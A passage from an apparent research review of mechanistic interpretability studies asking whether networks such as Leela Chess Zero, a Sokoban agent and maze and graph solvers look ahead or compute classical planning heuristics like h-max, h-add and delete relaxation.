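Higher ratings shifted this average deeper. For forks that attack the king and queen at once, the shift was 0.88 layers when a knight made the fork and 0.52 to 0.55 layers for pawns, bishops and rooks. But the average also shifted for quiet moves, and by 0.21 to 0.32 layers for blunders, to which the network assigned lower probability as the rating rose.

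The length of the calculation didn't predict the size of the shift. Litman compared puzzle solutions with the network's best other move in the same position. The extra shift was 0.15 layers for checkmates in one, 0.10 for checkmates in two and 0.12 for checkmates in three, with overlapping margins of error. It was 0.51 for the knight fork, although a player can recognise a fork from the board after a single move.

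For knight forks, one early head contributed about the same amount at every rating, while two later heads contributed four to eight times as much at the highest rating as at the lowest. The weights of one later head closely follow the knight's movement. Litman suggests that the network adds more specialised computations as the rating rises. This fits better with the network recognising richer patterns than with it looking further ahead, at least in a network that imitates people. It is weaker evidence about Leela, which learned from the results of a search.

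### Look-ahead or many learned patterns?

Someone could accept most of these measurements and still doubt that Leela looks ahead. A network with about 100 million parameters can store many tactical patterns, and the board and the rules never change. A stored pattern for "sacrifice the knight on g6, then give checkmate on h4" would include h4, so patching h4 would damage the pattern, and a probe could read h4 from it. The filtering wouldn't rule this out, since a network with 390,000 parameters might fail only because it can store fewer patterns.

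The differences between puzzle types also favour this explanation. A general procedure for trying out moves should work similarly whether or not two moves land on the same square, but Leela relies on different attention heads in the two cases. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

The piece-movement heads provide the best evidence against the view that Leela only recalls fixed patterns. Leela's choice of first move depends on information about what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet, and heads that match how the piece moves supply that information. This would be an inefficient way to recall a fixed pattern. L12H12 also responds to the same arrangement of captures at the third, fifth and sometimes seventh move, which suggests that Leela reuses some of the same mechanisms for different moves in a line.

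But the patterns could also be made of such reusable parts. A network might recognise that a rook can reach h4, that h4 attacks the king, and that the king has no escape, and then combine these facts without representing the position after the rook has moved. The distinction then depends partly on how look-ahead is defined. If it means using representations of future moves to choose the present one, Leela does it in many of these puzzles. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and didn't test whether Leela compares several, so their results don't show whether it searches.

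The findings also come from a narrow range of positions. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely, and they don't claim that Leela uses it everywhere. In a quiet position, rules of thumb may be enough.

Unfamiliar positions would be a better test. Cruz proposes studying positions unlike those in the training data, or chess with slightly different rules. For example, an experimenter could arrange pieces in ways that almost never occur in real games but still allow a short forced win. A network that works out what each piece can do after a move should still find many of these wins, while one that relies on stored combinations should fail more often as the arrangements become stranger. The experimenter could then check whether L12H12 and the piece-movement heads still carry the information that leads to the winning move.

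## The view that networks find task-specific methods: mazes and graphs

Mazes and graphs are simpler than Sokoban or chess, and researchers have worked out in some detail how a few small networks solve them. Several of these networks rely on a shortcut that works only for one kind of task. Mazes are of limited use for studying planning heuristics, however, because h-max, h-add and h+ all equal the true distance to the goal when a single walker moves through a maze and every step costs 1.

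### Why relaxation changes nothing in a maze

The squares of a 2×2 maze are labelled a, b, c and d clockwise from the top left, and a wall separates a from d. A walker at a has to reach d, so the shortest route is a–b–c–d and h* = 3.

Each move has only one precondition, that the walker is on the neighbouring square. h-max and h-add differ only when an action has more than one precondition, so here both assign 1 to b, 2 to c and 3 to d.

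In the relaxed task, the walker is still on a and b after reaching c, but this doesn't shorten the route. Every move in a relaxed plan starts either from a or from a square that an earlier move reached. Tracing the moves back from d therefore gives a route that the walker could take in the original task, so h+ is also 3.

A maze can show whether a network computes distances, but not whether it ignores what actions undo. Testing that requires a task in which an action uses something up. Suppose the walker must pass through two locked doors to reach the goal, and the only key breaks when it opens one of them. The walker can't reach the goal, but in the relaxed task the key doesn't break and can open both doors, so h+ is finite. None of the maze studies used a task like this.

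### An agent that looks for cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a convolutional network that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 area at the top right. In tests, it could be anywhere in the maze. The agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right corner.

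The researchers looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at some square, and used three distances to predict which way the agent would go. They were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance from that square to the cheese helped predict the choice even when they controlled for the number of steps along the path. In the four-square maze, the straight-line distance from a to d is 1, while the path takes 3 steps. Every delete-relaxation estimate follows the path around the wall, so none would explain why the agent prefers cheese that is close only in a straight line.

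About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels are active at the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations of these channels with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value also often made the agent head for the matching part of the maze. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too. In another edit, subtracting the difference between the activations with and without cheese made the agent seek the cheese less, but adding this difference had no effect.

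These experiments show that the network represents the goal's location and uses it. They do not establish how later layers turn that location into a route around the walls, the step in which any distance computation would have to occur.

### Transformers that store the map

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on mazes written as text. The input lists the pairs of connected squares in random order, followed by the start and the target, and the network then writes a route one square at a time. In their best network, linear probes could reconstruct the layout of the maze from the activations at the single token that marks the beginning of the route. They also found attention heads that mostly attend to squares one step away from the current one.

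The network's routes did not always follow this map. On 6×6 mazes without loops, it reached the target in 99.2% of attempts, but only 84.0% of its routes avoided crossing walls. Ivanitskiy and colleagues didn't change the stored map, so they couldn't tell how much the network relied on it.

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, changed the networks' internal representation of the maze. They used sparse autoencoders, which describe activations as a combination of a few active features out of many possible ones. In one of their two networks, each connection between two squares had its own feature. In the other, each connection had its own feature, and the connections also shared a general one. Switching on the feature for a missing connection could make the network plan a route through a wall.

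Adding connections worked better than removing them. In the second network, adding one succeeded in 35% of cases and removing one never did, but the mazes in the removal test had longer descriptions than any in training, and this network failed on those even without an edit. So only the first network gives evidence of a real asymmetry. This may be because later layers can still read an erased connection from the names of the two squares, which the edit leaves in the input.

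Any way of solving a maze requires knowing its connections, so a map stored in a network is equally consistent with every view of how the network solves mazes. Taufeeque and colleagues similarly note that the earlier maze studies describe what networks represent but not the algorithm the networks run.

### Filling dead ends

Recurrent maze solvers provide better evidence about the algorithm. These networks take a picture of a maze, apply the same layers repeatedly, and produce a picture of the route. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) gives an example where the output first shows two routes leading away from one end of the maze and then narrows to the correct one. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) reports that a network trained on 9×9 mazes with 30 repetitions solved an 801×801 maze when it ran for 10,000 repetitions.

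Such a network could be spreading distances outward from the goal, one square per round, or it could be filling dead ends. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) describes how dead-end filling works. A dead end has only one opening, so closing it off can't block the route unless it is the start or the goal. Closing it may turn the next square into a dead end, which can then be closed too. In a maze without loops, only the route is left.

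Both methods work locally and need more rounds in larger mazes. Their answers differ only when the maze has a loop. If we remove the wall from the four-square maze, the walker can go from a to d in one step, and a method based on distances would find this route. But every square now has two open neighbours, so dead-end filling has no dead end to fill and leaves all four squares in its answer.

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) compared one of the 2022 networks, DT-Net, with dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops. The outputs matched in 98.8% of the mazes, including some where dead-end filling gives the wrong answer. DT-Net left the loops in its answer, even when it ran for longer. These shared mistakes are much stronger evidence that DT-Net uses dead-end filling than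 equal accuracy would be, since two different methods can succeed equally often.

DT-Net matches dead-end filling only approximately. In training, the start was always a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues also allowed starts with several open neighbours, DT-Net's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would still have solved these mazes. DT-Net's activations also rarely settle, whereas dead-end filling stops when nothing is left to fill. After 3,000 repetitions on mazes of 19×19 squares or more, the activations usually alternated between two states, even though the answer was correct.

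Knutson and colleagues suggest that these networks may learn the simplest algorithm that fits their training data. New networks trained on mazes with a few loops solved far more mazes with loops but did worse on larger mazes, and the researchers could no longer identify an algorithm that explained the results.

Other recurrent solvers seem to have learned the same shortcut. *NeuralSolver* (2024) shows a network's internal state settling first at the dead ends and later along the route, although this evidence is only visual. In *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026), a small model learned to fill dead ends and solved none of the test mazes that contained loops. Its designers then added a hidden layer in which a square d steps from the goal first becomes active after d + 1 updates. With this layer and 11 more learned parameters, the model solved 99.9% of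 the mazes with loops. The result shows why a network trained only on mazes without loops might never need a place to store distances. It doesn't show that a network would develop one by itself, because the designers built it in.

*TACIT* (2026) argues against any search that spreads outward, based on a network that gradually transforms a picture of a maze into a picture of its solution. In all 20 samples tested, the beginning, middle and end of the route appeared at the same step. However, each step runs the picture through eight attention blocks, which could work out the route in order within that step, so the test rules out only a search that spreads from one step to the next.

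### Working backward through a tree

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a six-layer transformer trained on random binary trees with 16 nodes. The input lists the tree's parent-child links, followed by the goal (always a leaf) and the root. The network has to output the path from the root to the goal, and it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

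The first step is hard because nothing at the root indicates which branch contains the goal. Going backward from the goal is easy, because every node has only one parent. The network takes advantage of this:

1. In the first layer, attention copies the name of each parent to its child's token, and the name of the goal to the last token of the input.
2. In the second layer, attention finds the link that leads to the goal and copies the goal's parent to the last token.
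3. Each later layer does the same for the node that the previous layer found, climbing one level at a time.

With six layers, the network can climb at most five links. To test this account, the researchers replaced the output of a layer's attention head with its output for a different tree. They chose trees that had the same node at the level this layer should have reached, so if the account was right, the replacement would make no difference. For paths of up to five links, the network performed nearly as well as before. This is strong evidence for the account, because it predicted which replacements would be harmless.

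For longer paths, the network uses tokens it no longer needs, such as commas, to climb from several other nodes at once, and then joins the partial paths. Overwriting these tokens had no effect on paths of up to four links and a large effect on paths longer than five. The network also has a rule of thumb that favours children that are not leaves. Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only inputs that list the links from the leaves upward, and other orders may lead to small variations.

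These methods don't require the network to compute the distance to the goal. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that a one-layer transformer can trace the path from the goal to the root if it can write out the path node by node. But the method depends on each node having a single parent. If a node has several, the network has to follow all of them or choose among them.

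### What is reachable and how far away it is

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) studied networks that have to name the next node on a path to a goal. They used directed graphs without cycles, in which a node can have several predecessors. They found that the network stores, for each node, a set of nodes that can be reached from it. If node 1's set contains 3 and node 3's set contains 5, one attention step can add 5 to node 1's set, and this happens for all nodes in parallel. Since each step can join two sets, the distance they cover can double with every layer.

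To check this, they changed attention weights one at a time to see which mattered for a given graph, then looked for an unbroken chain of such merges leading to the answer. They found such a chain for almost all graphs in the trained networks, but not in an untrained network. Training had to include enough graphs with distant goals. A network trained on ordinary random graphs, where the goal is usually only a step or two away, did poorly when it had to look farther ahead.

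These sets record which nodes are reachable but not how far away they are. Even the layer at which a node enters a set is a poor guide to its distance, because the network often merges smaller sets than it could. A probe might therefore perfectly detect whether the goal is reachable from a node even if the network doesn't estimate the distance.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, make this distinction exact. They define a search policy with a horizon L:

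- Consider the unvisited children of the current node from which the goal is at most L − 1 steps away, and move to the first of these in a fixed order.
- If there are none, move to the first unvisited child.
- If every child has been visited, go back to the parent.

They prove that a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can carry out this policy with L = 1 + 2^(k−3). The radius of the test, L − 1, is 1 with three layers, 2 with four and 4 with five.

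The test only checks whether the goal is within the radius. Suppose the current node has two children, and the goal is three steps from the first child but only one step from the second. With three or four layers, only the second child passes, and the network reaches the goal in two steps. With five layers, the radius is larger and both children pass, so the network moves to the first child and takes the shortest route from there, for a total of four steps. A policy that minimised the distance would choose the second child every time, and Ma and Sojoudi treat that policy separately.

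The theorem describes what a transformer could compute but does not establish what training would produce. The proof about training covers only a two-layer network with a fixed first layer, and this network learns to search without look-ahead.

### Shortest paths from spectral coordinates

Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Journey*, trained two-layer transformers to write shortest paths in undirected graphs with up to ten nodes. They found no sign that the networks spread distances step by step. The first layer seems to give each link a set of coordinates, and the second compares the links at the current node with those at the goal. They turned this idea into an algorithm:

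1. Make a table with a row and a column for each link. Put 1 on the diagonal, −1/√(dᵢdⱼ) where links i and j share a node, and 0 everywhere else. Here dᵢ is the number of other links that share a node with link i.
2. Find the table's eigenvectors, which are lists of numbers that the table only multiplies by a constant (the eigenvalue). Use those with the smallest nonzero eigenvalues as coordinates for the links.
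3. From the current node, cross the link whose coordinates are closest to those of any link at the goal. Repeat until reaching the goal.

For a chain of five nodes, 1–2–3–4–5, a single coordinate is enough. Its eigenvalue is 0.5, and if the goal is node 5, the links have these values:

| Link | Coordinate | Gap to link 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2–3 | 0.71 | 1.71 |
| 3–4 | −0.71 | 0.29 |
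| 4–5 | −1.00 | 0 |

Starting from node 2, the algorithm compares link 1–2, with a gap of 2.00, to link 2–3, with a gap of 1.71, and moves to node 3. It then takes link 3–4 and finally 4–5. The gap ranks the links correctly, but it is not proportional to the number of steps left, since it falls by about 0.3, then 1.4, then 0.3 from one link to the next. A probe for the number of steps might still do fairly well on such coordinates, because the gap shrinks all the way to the goal.

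On new graphs, the network was right 99.42% of the time and the algorithm 99.32%. Distances between links in one network's activations correlated at 0.92 with the distances in the spectral coordinates. If this account is right, the network should need at least as many dimensions as there are links, and a graph with ten nodes can have 45. A network with 64 dimensions learned the task. One with 32 failed, but it could learn the task when the graphs had at most 25 links.

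This evidence is weaker than the evidence for backward chaining. Other ways of storing every link might need just as many dimensions. Spectral distances also tend to rise with the number of steps, so a network that stored ordinary distances could show a high correlation too. A more direct test would be to change a link's coordinates and check whether the path changes as predicted.

### The case for a relaxed wave

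Some of these methods resemble classical heuristics. The sets that Saparov and colleagues found only grow, like the layers of facts in FF's forward pass, although the sets can grow by several steps at once. The added layer in *Classical Energies* reaches one square farther with each update, as h-max does when it is computed from the goal. Backward chaining is similar to FF's backward pass. Someone who thinks that networks relearn relaxed estimates could argue that these networks have learned the core of the computation, and that mazes and graphs contain nothing for a relaxation to ignore.

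Relaxation is a reasonable description of the growing sets, but the sets aren't evidence that the network uses it. An exact breadth-first search produces the same sets in these tasks, because reaching one node never makes another unreachable. A maze with a breakable key could distinguish relaxation from exact search.

The comparison also doesn't cover every method. Dead-end filling too moves in only one direction, since it never reopens a square it has closed, but it closes squares based on their openings, not their distance from the start or the goal. The spectral coordinates depend on the whole graph at once. A wave that advanced one link per layer could not cover paths of up to nine links in a two-layer network, so if Cohen and colleagues are right, their network finds short paths without such a wave.

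## Do the networks estimate the distance to the goal?

In the Sokoban network's training, the step penalty alone makes the return fall as the distance to the goal grows, and discounting makes it fall faster. The discount rate of 0.97 reduces a reward's value by 3% for each step of delay. If only one box is left to place, the last push earns 11. With perfect play, the discounted return is then about 7.5 from 10 steps away, 4.6 from 20 and 2.6 from 30.

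The network may still choose its routes without using a distance, as evidence from its path channels suggests. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), the first version of a study of those channels, reports that the activations "do not capture plan length at all". Yet the network usually finds the shortest route for a box. The paper's explanation is that routes grow square by square, so a short one usually connects the box to the target first. The winner-takes-all mechanism then suppresses the others.

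### A longer route with a head start

If the network chooses the route that reaches the target first, a head start should let a longer route beat a shorter one. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with two routes from a box to its target, 13 squares long on the left and 7 on the right. Before the network began, they wrote both routes into its hidden state, except for the last two squares before the target. Both routes then reached the target, and the network kept the 13-square route and erased the other. They attribute this to the kernels that extend routes in a straight line, which brought the left route to the target with a higher activation. When they omitted three squares from the left route and two from the right, the network chose the right route.

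| Missing from the long route | Missing from the short route | Winner if length decides | Winner if arrival decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | short | tie | long |
| 3 | 2 | short | short | short |
| 2 | 3 | short | long | not reported |

The first test is more informative than the second, because six extra squares did not count against the longer route. The second test's result fits both explanations. The case in the last row would distinguish them most clearly, because the longer route would arrive first.

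The experiment covers one level and one network, and writing the routes in by hand may have removed a signal of their length. On very large boards, activations fade as a route grows. If they fell by 5% per square, the far end of a 7-square route would keep 70% of the starting value and that of a 13-square route 51%. The activation at the far end would then encode the route's length, giving the shorter route an advantage even if both arrived together. On boards of the size used in training, the fading may be too weak to matter. An experimenter could check by letting routes of different lengths grow by themselves and comparing the activations at their ends.

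The 2024 study of the same network includes another case that is hard to explain by distance. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with a single box next to a target and two equally long paths for the agent. The agent took three steps along the right path, walked back to the start, and then took the left path. After three steps, continuing right was six steps shorter than going back and taking the left path, so an agent comparing distances would have continued. The detour disappeared when the researchers edited the activations on the first step to favour one path. However, the agent may have been pacing to gain time, as it often does early in a level.

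Most other behaviour fits both explanations. In the levels that Bush and colleagues built with a short route and a long one, the undisturbed agent takes the short one, as it would whether it compared lengths or followed the first route to connect. In the 2024 study, the researchers steered the agent's pushes for four steps on a nearly empty level. When they stopped, the network represented a shorter route than the one they had imposed, and the agent followed it.

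### Rounds with and without a number

The growth of these routes resembles the rounds of h-max. To compare them on the same level, suppose the player's position doesn't matter, so each push only needs the box to be on the right square. H-max then spreads costs outward from the box by one square per round. The target gets the value 7 in round 7, through the short route. The long route reaches the target in round 13, at a cost of 13, but the target keeps the lower value.

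The network's routes grow from both ends. If each end adds one square per update, the short route closes after 4 updates and the long one after 7. The real timing is less regular, because the encoder fills in the first few squares at once and each direction has several channels. Once the short route has won, its squares hold directions for the box, but researchers have not found the number 7 stored anywhere in the path channels. The difference in length affected only the timing, which is not retained after the competition ends.

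A head start does not change the value h-max returns. If an experimenter filled in the correct costs for the first 11 squares of the long route and the first 5 of the short one, both routes would reach the target two rounds later, with costs of 13 and 7. H-max would still return 7, because it takes the lower cost regardless of when each cost arrives.

Arrival order could also produce mistakes in ordinary levels. Because the extension kernels favour straight lines, a route with many bends may develop more slowly than a slightly longer route with few. H-max counts a bend the same as any other step. Levels with a short, winding route and a longer, straighter one would test whether the network makes this mistake.

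### What the value head may count

The network's value head is a better place to look for a distance. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that it "likely counts" the active squares in the path channels. They did not test this directly, but the 2024 study gives some support. There, Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the value head's output from the activations of the main layers. The share of the variation that the probes explained depended on what they received:

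- With the whole board, it was 97.7% to 99.7%, depending on the layer.
- With only the average of each channel over the board, it was 95.2% to 99.5%.
- With a single square, it was 41.0% to 79.2%.

Averaging a channel discards where it is active but keeps how active it is overall, so the second result is what a count would produce. The first result is less surprising, because the value head computes its output from the last layer's activations.

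The averages could also reflect how many targets are still empty, which strongly affects the predicted return because each box placed on a target earns a reward and the level ends when all four are in place. A better test would compare positions with the same number of empty targets but different amounts of planned movement.

If the value head does count squares, its estimate would resemble FF's more than h-max's or h-add's, because the network, like FF, would form a plan and then compute a number from it. h-max and h-add never build a plan. This comparison is an inference that Taufeeque and colleagues do not make. It is also imperfect, since FF's plan is relaxed, while the path channels largely predict the moves the agent will actually make.

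Counting squares can also give a different total from counting steps. In the two-box corridor, the player takes seven steps from five different squares, moving off squares 5, 4, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 in turn. A count with one entry per square would give 5, which is also the value of h+, because neither adds anything for returning to a square. A count with one entry for each direction at each square would give the true distance of 7, since the player leaves squares 4 and 5 once in each direction. The network has separate channels for different directions and for near and distant moves, so either count is possible.

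Repeating two of the earlier experiments while recording the value head's output could test the suggestion. Removing the winner-takes-all kernels leaves two equally good routes active, so a value head that counts squares should predict a lower return, even though the box and target haven't moved. In the head-start experiment, it should predict a lower return when the 13-square route wins than when the 7-square route does.

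### Whether the network uses a distance to search

Even if the value head predicted the distance perfectly, that wouldn't show that the agent uses distance to choose moves. The network's last hidden layer feeds the policy head and the value head separately, so the policy head does not receive the predicted value. The prediction influences the policy only through training, and changing only the value head's output during play would not change any move. Leela's value head is also separate from its policy head, and it can give a high chance of winning to a position that the policy head would not choose to reach.

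Taufeeque and colleagues look for four components of search, including a heuristic, which determines the states to expand, and a value function, which determines the plan to choose when the search ends. Their "heuristic" is broader than a planning heuristic. In A*, it is the cost so far plus the estimated remaining cost, and the value function is the actual cost of the finished plan. The tree search in AlphaZero and MuZero chooses where to expand using a formula that combines the policy's preferences with the values found so far. The final choice then relies on values passed back up the tree.

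The Sokoban network differs most from A* in how it decides what to expand. It can extend routes at many squares during the same update and has no list of states to choose from, so it doesn't need a score to choose which square comes next.

One unexplained behaviour might still involve a distance estimate. Taufeeque and colleagues observed that routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of spreading in every direction, but only if the box and target are at most 10 to 15 squares apart. A* with a good heuristic also expands mostly towards the goal. However, the network could get the same effect from rough information about the target's direction, without estimating the remaining distance. A level where a wall blocks the direct path and the only route starts by leading away from the target could help to distinguish the two. Using the target's direction would favour growth towards the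 wall, while using an accurate distance estimate would favour growth along the route.

In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues also checked by eye whether the single-square probes gave different values to different plans, and found no such pattern. This is only weak evidence that separate values for each plan don't exist, because the researchers had trained those probes to predict the value of the whole position. Probes trained on the length of each candidate route would be a more direct test.

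The first version of the 2025 study calls the path channels' activations analogous to a value function, because their strength determines which route survives and when the network abandons a failing one. The later version instead lists ways they differ from a Q function, which predicts the return from taking a given action in a given state and then continuing to play.

The evidence better supports the more cautious wording, because the activations help select a route, as a value function would, but don't predict the return that the route would earn. In the head-start level, if every step is a push and the last one completes the level, the network's training rewards give a return of about 8.5 for the 7-square route and 6.5 for the 13-square route. A correct Q function would rank the shorter route first, but the path channels settled on the longer one. The activations also describe routes for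 individual boxes, while a Q function assigns one number to an action in the whole state.

### Steps remaining in other networks

Some networks built to guide planners estimate the distance to the goal because they were trained to predict cost-to-go. Networks trained only to act are a better test of whether such estimates appear without that training, but most of the evidence concerns what researchers can read from them. *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016) shows that a maze agent's value output rises as the agent approaches the goal. Any accurate prediction of discounted reward would rise in the same way, so the result reveals little about how the agent chooses its path.

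*What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (2022) examines individual units in an agent that has to reach a given point. The unit most useful for predicting where the target lies relative to the agent responds more strongly as the agent gets closer to it. This signal could track the straight-line distance, which can be much shorter than the path the agent has to take in a building with walls.

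Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5, a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, in *Progress Probes P^2*. They trained linear probes on successful demonstrations to predict the share of time remaining, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. On new successful runs in simulation, the probes explained 83% of the variation. Probes on PaliGemma, the image-and-text model on which π0.5 is based, explained 69%. Much of the robot's progress is therefore visible in the scene, though training on actions seems to make it easier for probes to read.

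These probes predict progress as a fraction of the run's length, so the target halfway through a task is 0.5 whether 20 or 200 steps remain. A planner comparing two states needs their distances to the goal on a common scale, which these fractions don't provide. Bhardwaj and colleagues used the estimate to detect failures by comparing it with the progress expected after the same amount of time. In simulation, their monitor gave a failed run a higher alarm score than a successful one in about 91% of pairs. Elapsed time may account for part of this, because a run that never succeeds lasts until the time limit and the expected progress keeps rising. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not test whether changing the activations would change the robot's actions.

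For language models, the evidence is mostly about upcoming moves. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a model navigated a grid, and the best probe predicted its next move correctly 66.5% of the time. Another probe predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% by chance. According to the study, the length of the agent's route is closely related to its progress towards the goal. But a probe that predicts a few moves doesn't give the total distance to the goal, and most of the five-move predictions were wrong.

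## Do the networks simplify the problem as classical heuristics do?

A network that never computes a distance could still simplify the task as a planning heuristic does. Delete relaxation ignores that actions can make facts false, and a pattern database with a small pattern ignores some of the variables. Boxes that obstruct each other in the real level may not do so in the simplified one, and this leads to characteristic errors. If the Sokoban network ignores the same interactions, it should make similar errors.

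Nearly all the evidence comes from that network. A maze with one walker has no such interactions to leave out, and researchers have not settled how Leela represents the opponent's replies.

### One board for all the boxes

A planner's state describes the whole board at one moment. In the first version of their path-channel study, Taufeeque and colleagues write that the DRC network has no unified state of this kind, and that "the network considers each box separately". None of the channels they labelled shows where all the boxes will be after the first box reaches its target.

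"Separately" can only describe the routes, because all the boxes share the same channels. An active square in a "box right" channel indicates that some box will leave that square to the right, but not which box. This may help explain why the network copes with extra boxes. Bush and colleagues show levels where it still connects boxes to targets with five or six boxes instead of the usual four.

Bush and colleagues also show five levels with no player on the board. The network still plans routes for the boxes, although in some of these levels the routes disappear after many steps. In ordinary levels, its plans for the boxes contain far fewer mistakes than its plans for the player, whose mistakes mostly concern walking between pushes. They suggest that the network first connects boxes to targets and then adds the player's movements where necessary.

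The network most resembles a single-box pattern here, although its path channels mainly mark squares on routes, while a pattern database holds a cost for every square the box could occupy. In a sum of single-box patterns, moving one box never changes the estimate for another, but in the network one box's route can suppress another's, because the winner-takes-all mechanism works on planned pushes at the same square, whichever boxes they belong to.

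The network's plan resembles a delete-relaxed plan in appearance. Under delete relaxation, a box stays on every square it has visited, so a relaxed plan amounts to a set of complete routes on one board. The path channels similarly mark squares for several boxes that will be there at different times. However, relaxed facts never become false, whereas the network can weaken a failed route through negative activation and removes each push from the plan after making it.

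### Two pushes over one square

Suppose box A has to be pushed right across an empty square, and box B later has to be pushed down from the same square. The boxes must take turns in the real level, but both can be on the square at once in the relaxed task, so the relaxed task doesn't determine which goes first. FF's layers record when each push first becomes possible, which depends on how far the boxes are from the square. If B starts closer, its push appears in an earlier layer, even if A has to go first.

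The network can represent the two pushes separately. Seven of its 20 box-movement channels are long-term, with at least one for each direction, and these represent pushes up to about 50 steps ahead. To see how the long-term and short-term channels work together, Taufeeque and colleagues averaged activations over squares where a move in another direction came first and a move down came later. The long-term "down" channels were already active before the first move, while the short-term ones became active only after it. After the first move, long-term activation fell for down, left and right, but not for up.

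The transfer depends on the update rule given earlier, in which a channel's value h is o · tanh(f · c′ + i · j). If the first push is to the right, it works as follows:

1. The long-term "down" channel feeds the o of a short-term "down" channel throughout.
2. The short-term "right" channel keeps j close to zero, so i · j is small and h stays small whatever the value of o.
3. After the push to the right, the encoder cancels "right" at that square.
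4. With this inhibition gone, j rises and "down" appears in the short-term channel.

For example, if o = 0.8, i = 0.9, and we ignore the carried-over term f · c′, then h is about 0.04 when j = 0.05 and about 0.54 when j = 0.9.

This is good evidence that the network represents the order of two pushes, which a relaxed plan does not. The evidence for the mechanism consists of average contributions to the gates. A stronger test would remove the inhibition and check whether the agent then makes the pushes in the wrong order.

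A network can also represent the order without working out why one box has to go first. Its two groups of channels can separate only "soon" from "later". The winner-takes-all mechanism doesn't act on the long-term channels, so they could hold two later pushes from the same square in different directions. No published result shows what would determine which push comes first.

The order in which the agent handles boxes is harder to find in the network than the directions of its planned pushes. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained one probe to find the box the agent would push next and another to find the target it would fill next. Their F1 scores were 74.2% and 54.3%, compared with 86.4% for push directions. Edits based on these two probes had the intended effect in only 5.5% and 4.6% of cases, far less often than edits to push directions. The network therefore contains some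 information about which box comes next, but the researchers couldn't reliably control it with these probes.

### Which box goes to which target

Delete relaxation and single-box patterns can send two boxes to the same target, whereas a matching assigns each box its own target. The network sometimes routes two boxes to one target at first and then redirects one of them, as Bush and colleagues show in five handcrafted levels.

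In one of these levels, the network routes both the upper-left and lower-left boxes to the leftmost target during the first three ticks, though the upper-left box can't reach any other target. The level with two boxes and one target along a wall has the same kind of conflict. Over the next two ticks, the network redirects the lower-left box to a target at the top right, which makes the level solvable. Bush and colleagues conclude that the network has learned that a box fills its target.

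Bush and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the behaviour and don't measure how often the network resolves such conflicts. A simpler process could also produce this behaviour. In another of the five levels, the redirected box joins a route that the network had already built from that box to a different target. Since routes grow backward from targets, an empty target's route may reach a box and then compete with the box's existing route. This would often give each box its own target without comparing the total costs of different assignments.

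A row in an open room could separate the two explanations. Put box Q on column 2, a target on column 4, box P on column 5 and a second target on column 8. If each box ignores the other, the numbers of pushes are:

| | Target on column 4 | Target on column 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Box P | 1 | 3 |
| Box Q | 2 | 6 |

A minimum-cost matching sends P to column 8 and Q to column 4, for a total of 5. The other assignment has a total of 7. If the first route to connect determines the assignment, P should go to column 4.

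The network distinguishes filled targets from empty ones. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found a channel in the last layer whose high values mark unsolved boxes and targets (F1 of 92.8%) and whose low values mark targets with a box on them (93.0%). But this channel describes the current board, which a relaxation also starts from. To show that the network goes further than a relaxation, an experimenter would need to find a signal for targets that planned pushes will fill.

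### Routes the player cannot carry out

A box may have a clear route to its target that the player can't use, because the player can't get behind the box to push it. Bush and colleagues show the network dropping such routes in five more handcrafted levels.

In the clearest example, a short route takes a box down into a corridor. The box would then block the corridor, so the player couldn't get to its left side to push it right. The player would also be cut off from another box and its target. The network starts with this route and replaces it with a longer one over the next few ticks.

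A pattern that contains only the box would accept the short route. A delete relaxation would too, because the corridor still counts as clear after the box has entered it, so the player can walk through. A pattern with the player and this box would detect that the player can't push the box to the right. Only a pattern that also includes the second box would detect that the player can't reach it.

The network's finished plan therefore accounts for more than either simple heuristic does, at least in these levels. The network might still have learned a rule of thumb against blocking corridors, which would give the same result without representing the player's future position.

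The network's first draft of a plan is closer to a solution to a simplified problem than its finished plan is. The draft may send two boxes to one target or use a route the player can't follow, and later ticks correct this. The closest classical method may be Cartesian abstraction, which also adds detail where its plan fails. The comparison is loose, because a Cartesian planner makes one refinement at a time, while the network changes activations across the whole board at once.

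### Do the failures match?

If the network relied on a relaxation, it should fail mainly where the relaxation is misleading. The reported failures only partly match this pattern.

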